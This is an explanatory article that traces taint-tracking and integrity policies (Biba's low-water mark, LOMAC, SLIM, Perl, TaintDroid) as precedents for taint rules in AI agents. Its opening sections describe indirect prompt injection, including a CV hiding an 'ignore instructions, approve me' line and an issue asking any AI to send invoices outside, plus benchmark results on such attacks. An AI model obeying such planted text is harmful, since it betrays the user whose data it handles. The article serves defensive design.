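# Biba's low-water-mark policy, Perl's taint mode and TaintDroid as precedents for taint rules in AI agents

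## What a taint rule for an AI agent does

A taint rule for an AI agent restricts what the agent may do after it has read content that an attacker could have written. In security engineering, a taint is a mark on data that records what kind of source the data came from, usually an untrusted one. Software marks content as it arrives. Before the agent does anything with consequences, such as sending an email or overwriting a file, the software checks the marks and allows or refuses the action. Operating systems, a scripting language and a phone system used versions of this idea long before anyone built agents on language models.

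### The loop an agent runs

A large language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a program that runs such a model and acts on its text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. The program builds the model's input, called the context or prompt, from standing instructions and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool, which is a function the developer has made available, such as one that runs a command or sends a message. The request names the tool and supplies its arguments. The program runs the tool, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. It repeats this, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final answer.

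The model only outputs a string that describes a call, and the application around it either executes that call or doesn't. FIDES, the system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), builds on this separation by checking the call before the application executes it.

The context also accumulates. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a web page that the agent fetched at step three is still part of the model's input at step forty. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version of the conversation, which may still contain something from the web page.

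### Instructions in the wrong place

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content an agent will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. He has no access to the recruiter's system and only wrote text that it later processed.

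Older injection attacks can be properly fixed. A database, for example, can receive a query and a user's input separately, so that it never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no such separation, because a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed and that designers should focus on safeguards outside the model. He repeats a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

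Models have become better at ignoring planted instructions, even without a taint rule. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran four recent models without one on the Slack portion of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted attacks, and every model resisted all 105 attacks. But those attacks are fixed, and real attackers adapt. Zhou and colleagues therefore also simulated the worst case, altering their system so that a model that met the planted text received only that text as its prompt. With no rule in force, between 114 and 310 of 735 injections then succeeded, depending on the model. With a taint rule none did, though the agents also finished fewer tasks (for Claude Opus 4.7, 351 with the rule and 523 without). Because the experiment assumes that the model gives in, it measures how well the rule protects once that has happened,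 not how often injections work in the wild.

A check outside the model makes the same decision whenever the marks are the same, however persuasive the injected text. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced an experimental release of FIDES for developers, describes the model as deciding what to do and the framework as deciding what may happen. The check can still make the wrong decision if the marks are wrong. In that release, a tool counts as trusted and public if its developer forgot to label it.

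### Integrity, and some terms from older systems

Computer security asks two separate questions about a piece of information. Confidentiality concerns who may learn it, and integrity concerns who may have shaped it. A bus timetable on a public wall contains no secrets, yet everyone at the stop depends on nobody having altered it. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force by K. J. Biba, makes the point with a database of interstate transport routes. All sorts of harmless programs may read it, but military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. A single secrecy level can't express both requirements, which is why the report gave integrity a scale of its own. High on that scale means trusted and low means untrusted. (Costa and colleagues draw their scale the other way up, with untrusted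 at the top. The substance is the same.)

By MITRE's definition, a system has integrity if people can trust it to keep to a defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code is good. An agent that has read only trusted text may still misunderstand its user and email the wrong file, and a taint rule won't catch that mistake.

The same report illustrates an indirect attack with poison that someone slips into food, and a restaurant kitchen will do for the other terms:

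- A **subject** is something that acts, such as a running program. In the kitchen it is the cook.
- An **object** is something that a subject reads or changes, such as a file. Here it is a jar on the shelf.
- A **label** is the mark itself: a coloured sticker on the jar.
- A **source** is the place where data receives its label, like the back door where staff put stickers on deliveries.
- A **sink** is the operation at which software checks the label. The kitchen's sink, confusingly, is the counter where plates leave for the dining room.
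- **Granularity** is the size of the thing that carries one label. The staff might put one sticker on a whole crate or one on every jar.
- **Endorsement** is raising the trust level of data after a check, as when an inspector tests a doubtful jar and changes its sticker. Perl programmers call this untainting.

Designers differ on which sources to trust. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted and worry about data that tools fetch. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), an untested design for the same kind of tracking, treats user input as untrusted too. That makes sense for a public chatbot, where the user may well be the attacker, but much less sense for an assistant working in its owner's mailbox.

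Granularity matters most. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six levels of detail at which developers can trace an agent's behaviour, from the whole run through the single tool call and its individual parameters down to stretches of a few words. MITRE had already stated the principle for choosing among such levels, which is that the mechanism has to be as fine-grained as the policy. If a policy treats parts of a file differently, a mechanism that controls only whole files cannot enforce it.

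An agent can carry integrity and confidentiality labels at once. In Microsoft's sample code, an agent reads a public bug report containing a hidden request to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. Reading the report marks the run as untrusted, and reading the password file also marks it as private. The comment tool doesn't accept private material, so the leak fails. If the hidden request had been to overwrite a file, the integrity label would have stopped it, because the file-writing tool won't run once untrusted text is in the context. Costa and colleagues point out that a confidentiality check alone limits what an attacker can extract but still lets him control the agent.

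### One issue, one email

Suppose a user tells an agent to read the newest issue on their project's public issue tracker, a web page where anyone can report faults in the software, and to email a short summary to Ana, a colleague. The user supplies Ana's address, but a stranger wrote the issue. It may be an honest crash report, but it may also end with a paragraph asking any AI that reads it to send the user's latest invoices to an outside address.

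The agent calls its issue-reading tool, and the text arrives with an untrusted label. What may the agent still do?

One approach keeps a single label for the model's whole input, the context label, and sets it to the lowest level of anything there. Once the issue arrives, the context is untrusted. If the email tool accepts calls only from a trusted context, the software refuses the email to Ana. It does so even when the issue is innocent and even though the user typed Ana's address himself, because the model composed the whole call, including the address, from input that contained a stranger's words. Microsoft acknowledges that this can be conservative, because after one untrusted issue the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the text. Its software can pass the blocked call to the user, whose approval amounts to manual endorsement.

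The alternative is to label each value separately. The user needs the mail to go to Ana, so the rule can require a trusted recipient while letting the body depend on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues work through an almost identical task, in which an agent summarises three emails and sends the summary to a named person on Slack. The main model never receives the untrusted text. The software stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The main model then asks for a separate model, which has no tools, to write the summary, and the software stores the result in a second variable. Finally, the main model proposes a message to the named person with the second variable as its body. When the software fills in the body, it allows the call because the recipient is trusted, even though the contents are not.

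Finer labels don't help if the main model reads the issue directly. Nobody can reliably tell which words of a model's input influenced which words of its output, so Costa and colleagues cautiously give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it received. If a model read the issue and then retyped Ana's address, the address would be labeled untrusted. The address has a separate label only because the software kept the stranger's text away from the model that chose the address.

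| What the agent proposes after fetching the issue | One label for the session | A label for each value |
|---|---|---|
| Show the user a summary | Yes | Yes |
| Email the summary to Ana | No, unless the user approves | Yes |
| Email Ana a fixed line saying that an issue has come in | No, unless the user approves | Yes |
| Email the summary to an address found only in the issue | No, unless the user approves | No |

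The top row assumes, as Costa and colleagues do, that answering the user counts as harmless.

Labels on values don't remove all of the stranger's influence. The separate model can also follow planted instructions, and Costa and colleagues describe an email that tells it to produce an empty summary. Ana could then get a blank message, or one telling her that a serious fault is trivial. A stricter rule could require the body to be trusted as well, but then the summary could not be sent. The task is also harder if the user says "email Ana only if the issue reports a security hole", since the stranger's text then affects whether any email is sent.

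A taint rule for an agent that operates a computer through its screen must set how finely to label what the agent sees, because a single screen mixes the site's own buttons with content posted by strangers. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) observes that treating the whole screen as untrusted would preserve integrity but make the agent useless.

### From 1977 to 2026

The low-water-mark rule, which lowers a whole program's trust to that of the least trusted thing it has read, goes back to Biba's 1977 MITRE report. Perl later gained a taint mode that marks individual values. Timothy Fraser's LOMAC brought the low-water mark to Linux in 2000 and 2001, and TaintDroid tracked marks through Android apps in 2010. FIDES, a system for AI agents, appeared in 2025, and several more agent systems followed in 2026.

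Some of the newer papers refer to these precedents explicitly. Zhou and colleagues lower a model's privilege to that of whatever source it has read, call this a low-watermark policy, and cite Biba. *ClawMMU* (2026), which protects agents' stored memory, gives any derived piece of memory the lowest authority among its inputs and calls this the classical low-water-mark policy. Costa and colleagues mention TaintDroid as an earlier system that settled for tracking copied data and left aside what an observer can infer from a program's decisions. The marked values in an agent clearly resemble Perl's, but similar design is weaker evidence of influence than a citation.

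TaintDroid was a confidentiality system. It marked private data already on the phone, such as the owner's location, and watched for that data leaving over the network. The low-water-mark systems and Perl's taint mode instead tracked untrusted data coming in, as does a rule that stops an agent from acting on an issue filed by a stranger.

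## Biba's low-water-mark rule

K. J. Biba developed the low-water-mark rule for a computer system that the US Air Force was funding in the 1970s. The system had to hold classified files, serve users with different clearances at the same time, and come with a formal proof that it enforced its access rules. The prototype was a version of Multics, a time-sharing operating system that ran on Honeywell machines. Other researchers had already written formal rules for keeping secrets, while Biba's report for MITRE, which first appeared in 1975 and which he revised in April 1977, dealt with integrity.

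One of Biba's examples is a library routine that finds the best route for military shipments. Many people need to use the routine, but very few should be able to change it. Otherwise an attacker could wreck a critical logistics program without touching it, by altering the routine it calls. Biba classes this as an indirect threat. In a direct threat, the attacker writes straight into the file he wants to damage. The system can stop a direct attack by checking only the program and the file involved, but to stop an indirect one it has to know, at each access, where the information originally came from and what path it took. Taint marks record this information and travel with the data.

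Biba excluded programs that are faulty or malicious from the start, because no rule about what a program may read can fix them. He left that problem to program verification, which means proving that code does what its specification requires.

Biba ranked information by how much damage sabotage could do to national security. He reused the names of the secrecy ranks, with TOP SECRET for "exceptionally grave" damage, followed by SECRET and CONFIDENTIAL. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, calls the names unfortunate, since information with TOP SECRET integrity may not be secret at all. Below, the names mean only high, middle and low trust.

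### The bathtub ring in ADEPT-50

Biba's rule has a precursor in a secrecy rule from ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the System Development Corporation built for the IBM System/360 Model 50 in the late 1960s. Linde's *The ADEPT 50 Timesharing System* reports four installations in the Washington area, which together ran ADEPT for 80 to 100 hours a week. The first was at the National Military Command System Support Center in May 1968.

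Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, explains how it kept track of secrets. When a user logged in, the system gave his job a fixed clearance, the lower of his own and his terminal's. The job could then open files up to that clearance, provided their owners had also given him access. As it did so, the system kept a running maximum:

A(e) = max(A(e − 1), A(f))

Here A(e) is the job's mark after it has opened its e-th file, and A(f) is the classification of that file. The mark starts at the lowest classification and can only rise. When the job created a new file, the system classified the file at the current mark. Weissman called this the high-water mark, after the ring that shows how high the water got in a bathtub.

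The reason for this method was that new files need a classification, most are made from old ones, and the highest classification among the old ones is a safe guess. Weissman says the method rarely classifies a file too low but tends to classify it too high when the job creates it late. If a user opens a secret file in the morning and types up a harmless memo in the afternoon, the memo is classified secret. In taint tracking this is called over-tainting, which means marking something that the source did not influence.

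Under Weissman's equations, the mark did not restrict the job itself, since the fixed clearance decided which files it could open. As a result, Landwehr explains, a Trojan horse (a program that looks useful but secretly does something else) could copy classified text into an existing unclassified file, because the system put the mark only on new files. Biba accepted the criticism in a footnote, where he says his own version of the policy would not let a subject write to anything less secret than itself.

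Biba then reversed the idea to protect integrity. Where a secrecy mark follows the highest level read, to keep information from people who shouldn't have it, his mark follows the lowest, to keep corruption out of things that people rely on.

### Three axioms

Write il(x) for the integrity level of x, s for a subject and o for an object. In plain notation, MITRE's three axioms are:

1. **Reading.** After s reads o, il'(s) = min(il(s), il(o)). The prime marks the subject's level just after the read.
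2. **Writing.** s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).
3. **Invoking.** s₁ may invoke s₂ only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁).

A subject may read anything, but when it reads something less trusted than itself, it is demoted to that thing's trust level. Running a program file counts as reading it, because the subject gets its instructions from the file, so a trusted subject that runs an untrusted program is also demoted.

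Biba treats invoking, or asking another subject to do something, as a form of writing because the request changes what the other subject does next. An ordinary call, where the caller waits for an answer, takes two invocations, one in each direction. Under the third axiom, only subjects at the same level can call each other and get an answer back by invocation. A TOP SECRET subject can hand a job to a SECRET helper, but the helper can't call back with the result. The helper could leave the result in a file, but the TOP SECRET subject would drop to SECRET by reading it.

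A full integrity level has two parts, a rank and a set of compartments, which are subject areas such as logistics or budget control. One level is at or below another only if its rank is no higher and the other level includes all its compartments. Two levels can therefore be incomparable, so "min" means the highest level that is at or below both. For example, if a SECRET subject with the compartments logistics and budget control reads a TOP SECRET file whose only compartment is logistics, the subject keeps its rank but loses budget control, even though the file has the higher rank.

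Biba's own example has no compartments. A subject S1 starts at TOP SECRET. There are two objects, O1 at TOP SECRET and O2 at SECRET. At first S1 can read and modify O1. Then it reads O2, and the first axiom gives

il'(S1) = min(TOP SECRET, SECRET) = SECRET.

Modifying O1 would now require TOP SECRET ≤ SECRET, which is false, so the system refuses.

| What S1 tries to do | Before it reads O2 | After it reads O2 |
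|---|---|---|
| Read O1 (TOP SECRET) | Yes | Yes |
| Modify O1 | Yes | No |
| Modify O2 (SECRET) | Yes | Yes |
| Invoke another TOP SECRET subject | Yes | No |

Reading O1 again doesn't raise S1's level, because min(SECRET, TOP SECRET) is still SECRET. If S1 had finished changing O1 before it opened O2, the system would have allowed everything. Two runs of the same program on the same files can therefore end differently because one opened a file earlier.

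### The theorem and its proof

The axioms guarantee that no chain of reads and writes, however long, carries information from a lower object to a higher one. Suppose subject s₁ reads object o₁ and writes o₂, then s₂ reads o₂ and writes o₃, and so on until sₙ writes oₙ₊₁. Biba calls this an information transfer path. His theorem is that if such a path exists under the low-water-mark rule, then il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁).

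The proof follows the chain from its beginning:

1. s₁ reads o₁. By the first axiom its level is now at most il(o₁). (It may be lower, if s₁ started lower or had already read something worse.)
2. s₁ writes o₂. The write succeeded, or there would be no chain. By the second axiom il(o₂) is at most the level of s₁, and therefore at most il(o₁).
3. s₂ reads o₂ and falls to il(o₂) or below, so it too is now at or below il(o₁). The same two steps repeat at every link. After the k-th read, the level of sₖ is no higher than the lowest of o₁ to oₖ.
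4. sₙ writes oₙ₊₁, and this write succeeded as well. So il(oₙ₊₁) is at most the level of sₙ, which is at most il(o₁).

So if o₁ is CONFIDENTIAL and the last object is TOP SECRET, the system must have refused at least one write along the way.

The proof doesn't depend on what programs do with the information they read, so it holds even if the attacker controls every program in the chain. This also makes the rule blunt, because opening a low-integrity file lowers a program's integrity level just as much if it ignores the contents as if it copies the whole file.

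Biba states two of the proof's assumptions, that each access is indivisible and that nobody else can use an object until the access is over. Without them, a subject could start writing to a TOP SECRET file, read a CONFIDENTIAL one halfway through, and finish the write with what it had just read. The theorem also relies on his requirements for any reference monitor, the part of a system that decides on accesses. The monitor must check every access, be protected from tampering, and apply the policy correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover information that reaches a program by a route the monitor doesn't treat as a read.

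The labels also have to be right at the start. Biba says his rules in general protect integrity only as far as somebody outside the system has assigned the levels properly. This is hard because a level can mean different things. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on the report, distinguishes between the quality of the information in an object and the object's importance. Biba defines levels by the damage sabotage could do, which is a measure of importance. Yet his first axiom uses them as if they measured quality, because it treats a TOP SECRET file as safe for a TOP SECRET program to read. If an important file already contains rubbish when somebody labels it, every program can read the rubbish without demotion and copy it into other important files without violating the theorem.

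The low-water-mark rule assumes that a subject's errors come from what it reads. A program can't leak a secret it has never read, as Purdue University points out, but it can introduce bad information without reading anything. A subject's label therefore also has to reflect how far the subject itself is trusted. For people, Biba suggests using their existing security clearances, arguing that someone trusted not to reveal information is unlikely to corrupt it on purpose. That may be reasonable for vetted military staff, but he offers no evidence for it, and the argument hardly covers carelessness.

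Biba says that a mandatory rule of this kind does little against accidental damage. A sufficiently trusted program will sooner or later make a harmful change by mistake, and the rule will allow it.

### "Rather disagreeable behavior"

Straight after the proof, Biba criticises the rule for its "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. Each time a subject reads something, the set of objects it may modify can shrink. That makes general-purpose programs awkward to write, because the programmer can't tell in advance which files the program will still be able to change when it needs to.

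Worse, a subject can lose access it needs to finish its job because of something it read, which later writers call self-revocation. Suppose a TOP SECRET logistics program opens the table of transport routes, looks up a detail in a SECRET file, and then tries to save its corrections to the table. The system refuses the save, even if the detail was accurate and no attacker was involved. The email agent that can't write to Ana after reading a stranger's issue is in much the same position.

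Nothing the subject does afterwards can raise its level again, because the first axiom only takes a minimum. Biba sees no way to recover except to reinitialise the subject, that is, restart it from scratch. If the program needs the SECRET file for its calculation, the new run will read it and drop to a lower level again.

All of this is consistent with the theorem, since the axioms require refusing that save. UC Riverside's course slides on LOMAC, the later Linux system, also describe self-revocation as consistent with the formal model but not with what a user expects.

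### What each alternative gives up

Biba worked out several other policies, and the example with S1, O1 and O2 shows how they differ in what they give up. Under each policy, S1 starts at TOP SECRET, tries to read the SECRET object O2 and then tries to modify the TOP SECRET object O1.

| Policy | Reading O2 | Then modifying O1 | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-water mark | Allowed, and S1 falls to SECRET | Refused | Predictable write access |
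| Strict integrity | Refused | Allowed | Access to less trusted data |
| Ring | Allowed | Allowed | Protection against indirect corruption |
| Low-water mark for objects | Allowed, and S1 falls to SECRET | Allowed, and O1 falls to SECRET | O1's trusted status |
| Audit | Allowed, with a record | Allowed, with a record | Any blocking at all |

Under strict integrity, levels never change. A subject may read only objects at or above its own level and modify only objects at or below it. The theorem about chains still holds, and its proof is shorter. At each link, il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ), so levels never rise along the chain.

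Strict integrity permits fewer runs than the low-water mark. Any run it permits contains no reads from below, so the same run would cause no demotions or refusals under the low-water mark, which also allows other runs. Biba nevertheless recommended strict integrity for Multics, mainly because of how each policy fails. Under strict integrity, S1 is refused when it tries to read O2, but it keeps its level and can carry on without the file. Under the low-water mark, S1 is refused later, when it tries to save, and by then nothing can be done about it. Biba also thought strict integrity was easier to understand and so easier to certify.

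But strict integrity puts many objects out of reach, and Multics had to enforce secrecy at the same time. Under both policies, a process can read a file only if the file is no more secret and no less trusted than the process. It can write to a file only if the file is no less secret and no more trusted than the process. So it can both read and write only files with its own levels of secrecy and trust. Biba conceded that some places would find the constraints too cumbersome.

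**The ring policy**, named after the protection rings in the Multics hardware, drops the restriction on reading and keeps the one on writing. Levels are fixed and subjects may read anything, so S1 can read O2 and write what it found to O1. The theorem therefore fails, even with a chain of one link. Direct sabotage is still impossible, since a SECRET subject can't write to O1, but each program must now check its own inputs to keep corrupt data out. According to Purdue University, the ring policy assumes that subjects process bad inputs correctly, while the low-water mark assumes that bad inputs may contaminate them. Biba thought the ring policy was a workable fallback where strict integrity was too restrictive, but he was clear that the system itself would then give no protection against a planted library routine.

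**The low-water mark for objects** lowers the labels of both subjects and objects. A subject that reads an object still falls to min(il(s), il(o)), and an object that a subject modifies now falls to the same minimum. S1 can save its corrections, but the route table becomes a SECRET file, and the next TOP SECRET program that reads it is demoted. Biba expected careless programs to lower every subject and object to the lowest level anyone had touched. The policy makes improper changes visible but doesn't prevent them, and he judged it ill suited to a computer system. Purdue University describes a milder version in which subjects keep their levels and only the objects they write to can fall.

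**The audit policy** also blocks nothing, but it leaves the real levels unchanged. Each subject and object gets a second value, its current corruption level, which is lowered by the same rule on reads and writes. After S1's work, O1 is still TOP SECRET but has a corruption level of SECRET, so an administrator can see that less trusted information may have got in. The value gives the lowest level of information that could have been used to change the object, and Biba notes that a detailed trace of the data a program used would make it more accurate. He suggests the audit policy for cooperative environments where any enforcement would be impractical, and warns that it reveals damage only after the fact.

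He left the choice among them to experience, but Landwehr found in 1981 that integrity policies had seen little use. Landwehr also cited another researcher, Bonyun, who thought strict integrity too constraining to be useful. Two secure operating-system kernels then in development, KSOS and SCOMP, were still due to enforce it. Their designers had specified only three levels (system administrator, operator and user), and it was unclear how they would assign these levels to objects in the system.

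## The low-water mark on working operating systems

Twenty years after Landwehr's survey, integrity rules had still not reached mainstream Unix systems. Fraser (2001) argued in *LOMAC* that they were too much trouble to use. Many projects had added mandatory access control to Unix, meaning rules that users can't override. But these broke existing software, made more work for administrators or changed how people used their machines, and typical users didn't think the protection was worth it. Fraser wrote LOMAC at NAI Labs, a security research group, as a version that typical users would accept. It is a module that an administrator loads into the kernel, the core of the operating system, and it worked with standard Linux 2.2 kernels and unmodified applications.

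### Two levels and nothing to configure

LOMAC has only two integrity levels. The kernel's background processes, the system's programs and libraries, and the configuration files in the `/etc` directory are at the high level. Ordinary users' files, downloads and network programs are at the low level. A file's level never changes. A process, which is a running program, starts at the level of the process that created it, and its level can only go down.

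In LOMAC, a low process can't modify a high file or send a signal (such as an order to quit) to a high process. A high process drops to low when it reads a low file or runs a low program. LOMAC treats every network interface as a low file, so a web browser or mail server drops as soon as its first data arrives, and nobody has to draw up a list of dangerous programs.

Users get their levels in the same way. When someone logs in at the machine itself, a high login program starts a shell, the program that carries out typed commands. An ordinary user's shell reads its startup files from the user's home directory, which is low, so the shell drops to low and everything the user starts from it is low too. The administrator's account, root, has a high home directory, so its shell stays high until it reads something low. LOMAC otherwise ignores who the user is. On plain Unix, an attacker who takes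 over a server running as root can change almost anything, but under LOMAC that server is low and can't change the system files.

In a message to the developers of TrustedBSD, a project to add security features to FreeBSD, Fraser (2000) wrote that he wanted "compatibility first and quality of protection second". He conceded that type enforcement, a rival method that limits each program to the privileges it needs, confines programs much more tightly. The low-water mark was attractive because one default configuration could suit every site and users never had to choose a role or level.

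Fraser applied the same preference in choosing which files would be high. Making more files high protects more of them from low processes, but it also makes LOMAC refuse more writes, which reduces compatibility. In general, he made root's files high and ordinary users' files low. Unix already stops ordinary users from changing root's files, so it would have refused most of the writes that LOMAC refuses.

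This leaves a lot unprotected. For example, a compromised mail server can delete users' files, because both are at the low level. An earlier version of LOMAC could run with a middle level for most user files and an internal network. This protected more, but users had to open one text editor for middle files and another for low ones, and Fraser left the middle level out of the later prototype.

Nobody had formally studied LOMAC's usability, so Fraser offers an anecdote. On 31 January 2001 he reinstalled LOMAC on the workstation of NAI Labs' chief scientist and forgot to tell him. The scientist didn't notice for 11 days, until Fraser mentioned it. Fraser admits that the scientist had used the machine only lightly. LOMAC also demotes an ordinary user's shell at login, before the user has begun any work that a demotion could interrupt, so the anecdote hardly tests the mid-task demotions that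 troubled Biba.

### What it cost in speed

Fraser compared Linux with and without LOMAC 1.1.0 in three sets of tests. He built the Linux kernel from its source code on a 450 MHz Pentium II, averaging ten runs after one uncounted run to fill the machine's caches. He then had a Sun workstation imitate 32 clients of an Apache web server on a 133 MHz Pentium, in 47 trials of ten minutes each. Finally, he ran a suite of small Unix tests 21 times on the first machine. These are some of the results:

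| Test | Without LOMAC | With LOMAC | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the kernel | 269.61 s | 278.05 s | 3.1% |
| Web server throughput | 8.327 Mbit/s | 8.305 Mbit/s | 0.3% |
| Copying files in 4,096-byte pieces | 81,379 KB/s | 79,078 KB/s | 2.8% |
| Copying files in 256-byte pieces | 34,393 KB/s | 31,131 KB/s | 9.5% |
| Sending data through a pipe | 263,124 loops/s | 234,225 loops/s | 11.0% |
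| Launching programs | 642.4 loops/s | 537.0 loops/s | 16.4% |

The kernel build is closest to what a user would notice, although Fraser notes that such a large task tends to hide the extra work in the kernel. The web result is less informative than it seems because the difference is smaller than the variation between trials. The two machines also shared a 10 Mbit/s cable that was already carrying more than 8 Mbit/s, so the cable may have been the bottleneck in both cases.

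LOMAC did its work on each request to the kernel, so copying a file in small pieces took longer than copying it in large ones. Launching programs was slow because LOMAC found a file's level by comparing its path with 25 rules, one after another, and repeated this search every time a process opened or ran a file. Fraser had not yet tried to speed up the search.

### `ps auxw | less`

On Unix, the command `ps auxw | less` lists the running processes with `ps` and shows them one screen at a time with `less`. The vertical bar creates an unnamed pipe, which carries the output of `ps` into `less`. When Fraser ran this command at the high level on early LOMAC prototypes, he often got an empty screen.

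1. `ps` and `less` both start high, and so does the pipe between them.
2. `ps` collects its information from `/proc`, a set of files through which the kernel describes the running system. Some of these files are low, so reading them demotes `ps`.
3. `ps` tries to write its list to the pipe. The pipe is still high, so LOMAC refuses.
4. `less` receives nothing and shows nothing.

This is self-revocation in a command that administrators use every day. The user sees a blank screen, with no hint that a security rule caused it.

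Fraser fixed this by treating a whole process group as one subject. A Unix shell puts the programs of one pipeline into a process group, which users know as a job, so when `ps` reads a low file, `ps` and `less` both drop to the low level. The pipe no longer has a level. LOMAC ignores reads and writes on it, but makes sure that only members of the same group use it. The output of `ps` now reaches `less`, and no high process ends up holding low data, because `less` is already low.

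The fix makes the command work but over-taints `less`, demoting it before it has received anything. It would demote `less` even if `ps` then produced no output.

The fix worked well for pipelines that shells create, but Fraser had problems with some jobs run by `cron`, the Unix service that starts commands on a schedule. He attributes this to how those jobs use unnamed pipes. The fix requires each pipe to stay within one process group, which shells routinely arrange but other programs may not. In his next pre-release, he experimented with giving pipes levels again.

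Robert Watson, a FreeBSD developer whom Fraser was answering, had suggested treating terminal data in pipes as unlabeled. He thought demoting a whole pipeline was correct according to the model but impractical. Fraser didn't want to stop checking pipes because Unix programs use them so often, and in both of his own solutions a process that reads low-integrity data from a pipe is still demoted. FreeBSD later got a version that labels individual processes, and in *PERFORCE change 20065 for review*, Watson (2002) wondered whether it would behave enough like LOMAC's process groups for pipelines to work.

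### Programs that LOMAC never demotes

A few programs exist to read low data and write high files. `pump` asks a server on the network for the machine's connection settings and writes them into files in `/etc`. `syslogd` collects log messages, including those of low processes, and writes them to the high system log. Fraser acknowledges that `pump` in effect lets a remote server command it to edit `/etc`, which is exactly what he designed LOMAC to prevent.

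His answer was a short list of trusted programs that LOMAC never demotes. They get no other privilege, so an attacker at the low level gains no power by running one.

LOMAC also had to trust `sshd`, the program that lets administrators log in securely from another machine. Other remote-login programs drop to the low level as soon as they read from the network, so any shell they start is low. If `sshd` dropped too, remote administration would be impossible. Because it keeps its level, it can start a high shell for the administrator, and the shell itself never accesses the network.

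The last trusted program is `lup`, which lets an administrator copy a low file, such as a downloaded update, into the high part of the system. It keeps extra logs, and Fraser presumes that the administrator has checked the file first. This is manual endorsement, and LOMAC cannot verify that the check took place.

If an attacker takes over a trusted process running at the high level, LOMAC won't stop it from damaging the rest of the high-level part of the system. The risk is hard to avoid because the programs that need trust are the ones that handle outsiders' data. For example, a bug in how `pump` reads a server's reply would let an attacker in at the high level.

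### Files that are already open

Biba's proof assumes that each access is indivisible, which takes some effort on a real system. Early versions of LOMAC copied the name of the file a program requested, checked the copy, and then let the kernel fetch the name again from the program's memory. A program could swap the name between the check and the use. Fraser fixed this by handing the kernel the same copy LOMAC had checked.

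Files that a process opened before its demotion are a harder problem. Unix normally checks permission only when a process opens a file, and the process can then write to the open file repeatedly without another check. If a process opens a system file while at high integrity and then reads low-integrity data, it still has the system file open.

LOMAC compares the levels again on every ordinary write. Fraser pointed out to Watson that this is quick, makes the correct decision and needs no mechanism for revoking permissions. But a process can also map a file into its memory and change the file by changing that memory, without going through the kernel. In 2001 LOMAC didn't control this, so a process could bypass the whole scheme. It also lacked adequate controls on shared memory and several other channels between processes.

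FreeBSD's version of LOMAC has settings, listed in its manual page *mac_lomac (4)* (2002), under which a demoted process may lose access to shared mapped files. In October 2002 the developer Brian Feldman turned this revocation on by default, calling it "pretty important to LOMAC operation". The policy as a whole stayed off unless an administrator enabled it.

*LoMAC module* (Bolshakov, 2007), a post to FreeBSD's security mailing list, includes a test program in which a high process opened a low file for reading, kept its high label, and then successfully opened a high file for writing. The test doesn't show a defect in demotion, because the program never read from the low file and, according to the manual, demotion accompanies a read operation. The list's index for that week (FreeBSD, 2007) shows no reply.

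Linux developers argued the problem out at length over SLIM, a low-water-mark module from IBM. Its developers proposed that when a process at the user level read an untrusted file, SLIM would first take away its write access to every user-level file, including those it had open. Cox (2006), a Linux kernel developer replying on the kernel's mailing list, objected that this often means little, because data can leave through an open file in many ways. He named memory mapping and shared memory, and described a race between two threads, which are parts of one program that run at the same time. His example concerned secrets, but an attack on integrity would go like this:

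1. The first thread starts writing a block of memory to a trusted destination. The kernel checks the process's level and approves.
2. The write has to wait, perhaps for a slow device.
3. The second thread reads untrusted data into the same block of memory. The system demotes the process and withdraws its write access.
4. The write resumes. It has already passed its check, so the untrusted data goes through.

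When another developer questioned the details, Cox admitted that his example wasn't quite right, but he maintained that a write may already be under way inside a device driver, too late for a change to the process's permissions to stop it. He thought Linux needed a general way to revoke access to open files, and it didn't have one.

Safford (2006), an IBM researcher on SLIM, replied that most applications start at the right level and that few of those that drop have any access to revoke. Where SLIM couldn't revoke access safely, it would refuse the read and leave the process at its level, as Biba's strict integrity policy does for every read from a lower level.

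Smalley (2006), of the US National Security Agency, thought the change made SLIM's rules confusing and left code that was "still neither simple nor safe". He would have preferred to drop revocation, document the limitation and check levels on later reads and writes. IBM's developers worried that the checks would be slow, though Smalley thought they would be fast, and the developers knew of no way to recheck memory-mapped files. Smalley also found that SLIM's test for whether a demotion was safe could give false alarms. One process could trigger them by looking at another's entries in `/proc`, and SLIM would then keep refusing the second process's reads.

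By January 2007 another developer was asking whether SLIM was useless by design, since programs could work around its revocation. Zohar (2007), who co-wrote SLIM, answered that they couldn't, because SLIM refused the read whenever revocation was impossible. She conceded that users might find these refusals annoying but said they had happened in only a few cases in testing, without giving a count.

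*Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, from Stony Brook's Secure Systems Lab, describes a later Linux module designed mainly to stop a process from opening a low-integrity file when the demotion would take away access the process already relies on. The module tracks information flows to work out when this would happen. A program is more likely to cope with a file that won't open than with a write that suddenly fails. Flow tracking also covers sockets, which connect separate programs and which LOMAC's process groups don't handle.

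### Smaller exceptions in UMIP

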